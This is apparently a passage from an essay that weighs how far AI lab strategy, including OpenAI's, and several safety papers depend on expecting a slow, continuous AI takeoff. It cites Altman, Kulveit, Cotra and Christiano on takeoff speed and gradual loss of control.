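Altman gives the best support for the claim, because he cites the benefits of a slow takeoff as a reason for OpenAI's strategy. He calls a slow takeoff safer, though, which is different from predicting one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is a reconstruction of his reasoning by two outsiders who had no contact with OpenAI's leadership. They note that Altman usually refers only to a slow takeoff, and they added "continuous" because they thought it made the case stronger and was probably what he meant. They also quote *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggest an agreement to limit how fast AI's abilities grow each year. The three would have little need for such a limit if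 they were certain that takeoff would be gradual.

The citations in the two 2025 papers support the claim only weakly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which considered a sudden loss of control unlikely and warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe". They do not cite his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, and they rely much more on economics and political science. They also cite a 2002 paper in which Bostrom warned that competition might slowly erode human values. They argue that even gradual progress is dangerous, so they don't have to believe that progress will be gradual. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Christiano's definition of slow takeoff only in a footnote. The footnote is attached to a remark that automated industry would start growing gradually because people would have to help build the first advanced robots.

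In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world. If she is right, these people may feel comfortable with existing institutions because they expect AI to change the world slowly, whether or not they expect sudden jumps in its abilities.

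The influence could also run the other way, since a company that wants to build AGI quickly has a motive to believe that doing so is safe. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* expected people to suspect this kind of motivated reasoning even if the argument was sound.

Better evidence would come from checking whether people who changed their minds about takeoff also changed their plans. In 2018, Christiano expected a slow takeoff and recommended preparing. By late 2026, he expected very rapid progress and had called for a pause. His case fits the idea that beliefs about speed affect which plan people choose, but he wanted people to prepare both times.
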